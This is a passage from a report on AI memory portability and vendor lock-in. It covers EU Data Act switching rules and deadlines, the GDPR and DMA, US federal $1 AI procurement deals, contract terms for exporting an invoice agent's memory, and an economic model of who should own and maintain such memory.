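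It excludes data that are protected by intellectual property rights or are a trade secret of the vendor or a third party. The vendor might reasonably withhold its formula for ranking search results, but a sentence about Marek's manager seems unlikely to reveal a secret. The contract must list every category of internal data that the vendor will hold back on these grounds, and the exemptions must not impede or delay the switch. Read literally, the exclusion of third parties' secrets could even cover Harlow's surcharge terms, although the manufacturer negotiated them itself. This is very unlikely to be the intention, and a contract can easily rule it out.

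If the vendor trained a model on the manufacturer's ledger, it probably doesn't have to hand over the resulting weights, because vendors need not transfer protected assets or develop new technology when a customer switches. The manufacturer would get back the ledger entries it supplied, which it could use to train another model. The vendor also doesn't have to ensure that the new agent works as well as the old one. Only providers of basic infrastructure, such as servers, must help the customer reach comparable performance. Other vendors must offer open interfaces free of charge and, until the EU publishes common standards, export the data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format.

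The Act also sets time limits. Suppose the manufacturer gives notice on 1 March. The notice period can last at most two months, so the transfer starts by 1 May and should finish within 30 days, by 31 May, while the agent keeps working. The vendor must then keep the data available until at least 30 June before erasing them. A vendor that can show that a 30-day transfer is technically unfeasible may take up to seven months, and the customer may extend the transfer period once.

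Until 12 January 2027, vendors may charge only the direct cost of a switch, and from that date they may charge nothing for it. Subscription fees and penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early don't count as switching charges. Vendors may also continue to charge for data transfers, at cost, when a customer uses two services in parallel. The manufacturer might therefore pay a little for data transfers if it runs its new agent alongside the old one.

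Two exemptions could affect agents. Vendors of mostly custom-built services may still charge for switching, though most of the other duties apply to them. None of the switching rules apply to non-production versions that a vendor provides for a limited time for testing. Some of the memory features compared earlier were still previews or test versions. A customer that relies on one for real work could argue that it is effectively a production service, but it would be safer to get export rights in writing.

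The EU may soon change some of this through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). It would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data but let organizations treat a request as excessive if they can show that it was made with abusive intent. Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only when the Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

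National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes two new Data Act exemptions in the Council's draft, both for contracts made before the rules took effect in September 2025. One covers standard services that a vendor has largely adapted to one customer, and the other covers smaller vendors of services other than infrastructure. Neither would let a vendor keep charging customers to switch. The manufacturer's contract is probably too recent for either exemption. The draft would also state expressly that vendors may charge penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early. Once switching charges end, those penalties may be the main fee for leaving.

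### Whether the Digital Markets Act helps

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) places extra duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies that the European Commission designates for particular services, such as a search engine or an app store. ICLE, a law and economics research center, explains that an AI product on its own falls outside the DMA unless it fits one of the law's listed categories. One of those categories is "virtual assistants", so the Commission might be able to apply the DMA to chatbots without a new law.

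It has not done so. The Commission published its first review of the DMA on 28 April 2026. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, the review left the list of services unchanged and did not add generative AI, since the DMA had been in active use for only two years. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wants the Commission to immediately designate the dominant AI assistants as virtual assistants. MLex's *AI and cloud warrant further DMA scrutiny, EU's review report says* (2026) reports that AI and cloud will be a priority for the Commission.

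The DMA may apply to cloud services first. The European Commission says in its report on the DMA for 2025 that it opened investigations into whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. For now, neither Marek nor the manufacturer can count on the DMA. The table shows what the other two laws offer them for each part of the note.

| Part of the note | Can Marek move it (GDPR, Article 20)? | Can Marek see it (GDPR, Article 15)? | Can the manufacturer export it (Data Act)? |
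|---|---|---|---|
| His phone number | No, without his consent or a contract with him | Yes | Yes |
| His habits | No, and doubtful even with consent | Yes | Probably, as output |
| The guess about his manager | No, not even with consent | Yes | Probably, as output |

### The one-dollar deals

The Data Act's switching rules also cover customers on free plans, so that vendors can't use a free offer to trap them. Critics say the nearly free offers that the US government has accepted are such a trap. In August 2025, agreements with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, gave federal agencies access to ChatGPT and Claude for $1 per agency and to Gemini for 47 cents. Michael Garland, a government procurement lawyer, reviewed the dispute in a June 2026 commentary for Federal News Network.

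Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the US Air Force and Space Force, protested federal deals with AI vendors to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints about federal contracts. He called the deals "100% designed to get people locked in." They covered the vendors' chat products but generally not the programming interfaces that agencies would need to build software that works with several vendors' models. The GAO dismissed the protests in December because it lacked jurisdiction, so it did not rule on whether the deals create lock-in.

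By May 2026, 3.4 million government users had access to AI through these and similar deals, according to the GSA. That figure doesn't show how many people use the tools or how much the tools have learned about their work. Garland warns that the price could rise as dependence grows, and compares the $1 deals with the $930 million a year that the Department of Veterans Affairs pays for Microsoft software. The comparison is weak evidence for his warning, because the Microsoft contract follows decades of use and covers many products.

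The GSA has proposed a contract clause that covers data ownership. Garland replies that owning data differs from being able to use them. He compares a customized AI system to car parts that fit only one chassis, and argues that an agency that leaves loses everything the system has been built to do. This is largely true of fine-tuned models but too pessimistic about written notes, which other models can read and often use well, as in the experiments described earlier. Garland also thinks it is too early to write portability into contracts, because nobody can define what it would mean to move an AI system. But a buyer can demand its own records as text without defining portability for every future system.

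### Contract terms that secure an exit

The Data Act's list of required terms is a good starting point for any contract, including one outside the EU, but it leaves gaps for an agent with memory.

| Subject | What the Data Act requires | What to add for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Structured, commonly used and machine-readable | Every memory as plain text, with its date, source, status and a documented meaning for each field |
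| Raw history | Export of input and output data | Full logs for the life of the contract, or continuous delivery to the customer's own storage |
| Derived notes | Export, except listed categories that would reveal trade secrets | Notes, summaries, graph entries, skills and past versions named as exportable; permission to use them with a competitor's model |
| Time limit | At most two months' notice and normally 30 days for the transfer | A full export within five working days at any time, without giving notice to leave |
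| Deletion | Erasure after a retrieval period of at least 30 days | Erasure that covers notes, indexes and backups, with written confirmation |
| Test transfer | No requirement | One full export a year into another system, with the vendor correcting failures at its own cost |

The term on raw history matters because a right to export can't recover logs that the vendor has already deleted. Under the GDPR guidelines, an organization doesn't have to keep personal data longer just in case someone asks to move it.

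The deletion term closes a possible gap in the Data Act, which requires erasure of data that the customer generated directly or that relate directly to the customer. A vendor might argue that it may keep the note about Marek because the agent wrote it and it describes someone at another company. The contract should therefore cover such notes explicitly. It should also let the customer postpone erasure until it has checked the export.

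The contract needs a measurable standard for the test transfer. It could require that every test record arrive with its text, date and source intact, and that the record counts match. The vendor can't reasonably guarantee how well a competitor's model will perform with the notes, so the customer still has to run the replacement drill.

A small manufacturer may not be able to change a large vendor's standard contract. It can still compare vendors on these terms before signing, and the Data Act requires vendors to provide the contract in advance. If a vendor refuses continuous delivery, the manufacturer can schedule its own weekly export.

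### Why one owner may be the wrong answer

Laws and contracts can settle who may take the memory, but they don't ensure that anyone keeps it accurate. Chen, Qin and Lin (2026), in *Beyond Provenance*, study this problem with an economic model of an AI memory about one person. Copying the memory costs nothing, and one company's use of it leaves just as much for others. But the memory goes out of date, and keeping it true takes work from both the person, who corrects it, and the platform, which maintains the software. If *Q* is the quality of the memory, *δ* the share that goes stale in each period and *Y* the upkeep, then

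*Q*(next period) = (1 − *δ*)*Q* + *Y*.

The first main result is that no division of the income gives both parties the right incentive. Suppose each unit of upkeep is worth 10 euros in total, and each party can supply *x* units at a cost of *x*²/2 euros. The tenth unit then costs about 10 euros, so ideally each party would supply ten. Together they would create 200 euros of value at a cost of 100, a gain of 100.

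If the platform owns everything, it supplies its ten units and the person supplies none, for a gain of 50 euros. If the person owns everything, the roles are reversed and the gain is the same. If they share the income equally, each receives 5 euros per unit and supplies only five units. That creates 100 euros of value at a cost of 25, so the gain is 75, which is more than with one owner but still short of 100. To reach 100, each would have to receive the full 10 euros per unit, but there are only 10 euros per unit to share.

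In the full model, the person also suffers harm whenever someone uses the memory, for instance when a seller uses it to guess how much she would pay. Chen and colleagues calculate that ownership by the person beats ownership by the platform if

*k*ₛ(1 − *λ*)⁴ > *k*ₚ(1 − 2*λ*).

Here *k*ₛ and *k*ₚ measure how productive the person and the platform are at upkeep, and *λ* is the harm per use, as a fraction of the most any buyer would pay. If *λ* is 0.1, the person has to be about 22% more productive than the platform for her ownership to be better. If *λ* is 0.5 or more, her ownership is always better. When the two are about equally productive, a suitable division of the income is better than ownership by either.

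The second main result is that wider use can shrink the supply of good memory. Let *n* be the share of potential buyers who use the memory. Suppose the platform keeps all the revenue, and the person corrects the memory only because it also helps her. If both are equally productive, upkeep is

*Y* = (*u* − *λn*) + *n*(1 − *n*),

where *u* is her own benefit. The first part is her upkeep, and the second is the platform's. With *u* = 0.3 and *λ* = 0.4, upkeep is 0.18 + 0.21 = 0.39 when 30% of buyers use the memory. If use doubles to 60%, upkeep falls to 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.30. The platform does slightly more, but the person does much less, and in the long run the memory's quality falls by 23%. Portability can have this effect if it lets more companies use the memory.

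Chen and colleagues nevertheless recommend requiring portability, because a platform has no reason of its own to make leaving easier. They would combine this requirement with payments to the person, which would rise with the memory's use and quality. A single payment wouldn't work, because it would give her no reason to correct the memory afterward.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that there is one platform and one person, that both know how the memory is used, and that every record of its origin is genuine. It also assumes that contracts can't reward each party's effort directly, and that harm rises in proportion to use and can be measured in money. Chen and colleagues tested the result about wider use only in a simulated economy, where the model correctly predicted whether more use would raise or lower quality about five times in six. They say their conclusions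 would be overturned if people were found to contribute almost nothing to keeping memories accurate, because the second effect would then disappear and ownership by the platform would be efficient.

### How far this applies to a company

Maintaining the invoice agent's memory also takes two parties, because staff correct the notes and the vendor runs the search. But the manufacturer can make corrections part of Ines's job and pay the vendor for measured results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such contracts could solve the incentive problem. Companies are better placed to write them than individual chatbot users.

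The argument about wider use applies even less to an ordinary change of vendor. If the manufacturer moves its memory and the old vendor erases its copy, the memory still has one user. The argument would matter if the vendor passed what it learned to other customers. If a competitor learned from the vendor that the manufacturer accepts 3% from Harlow and used this in its own negotiations, the manufacturer might stop explaining its exceptions to the agent.

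Something similar can happen inside the company. Ines does much of the upkeep, and some of the notes describe how she works. If managers use them to judge her speed or plan her replacement, she has good reason to correct the agent less often. The memory might then get worse, even if the company owns every record. The company could limit how managers use notes about staff and count time spent on corrections as work. Chen and colleagues leave memories about several people out of their model, so it can't show how to balance Ines's interests against Marek's and the company's.

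### The case that portability improves products

The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) emphasizes a benefit that a model with one platform can't include. If people can leave, it argues, services have to compete on quality instead of relying on lock-in. It proposes five principles:

- Users can download their personal data or have one AI service send them directly to another.
- Portability covers personal data, including data that customize the service, but excludes model weights and training data.
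- Services use open technical standards and exchange data in both directions.
- They communicate through open protocols and don't impose unduly restrictive terms.
- Both sides of a direct transfer check each other's security and privacy practices.

The second principle would help Ines more than a strict reading of Article 20, because preferences ChatGPT inferred about her also customize the service. DTI's *A turning point for AI portability* (March 2026) calls for shared ways to move "higher-level memories" as well as conversations. It adds that direct transfers between services remain rare, although the GDPR requires them where technically feasible, and questions whether infeasibility is still a plausible excuse.

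DTI offers few measurements to support its claim about competition. The import tools that Anthropic and Google have built suggest that vendors compete for each other's customers, but a vendor can welcome imports while making exports difficult. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether competition would lead to portability without a legal requirement, because every established vendor benefits when customers find it hard to leave.

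The two positions conflict less if moving a memory doesn't leave extra copies in use. Under the GDPR, a transfer doesn't automatically delete the original, so a person who moves her data may end up with two companies holding it. The Data Act, however, requires erasure after a completed switch. A customer that can export memories easily and have the originals reliably deleted can make vendors compete for its business without adding to the number of companies that hold notes about Marek.
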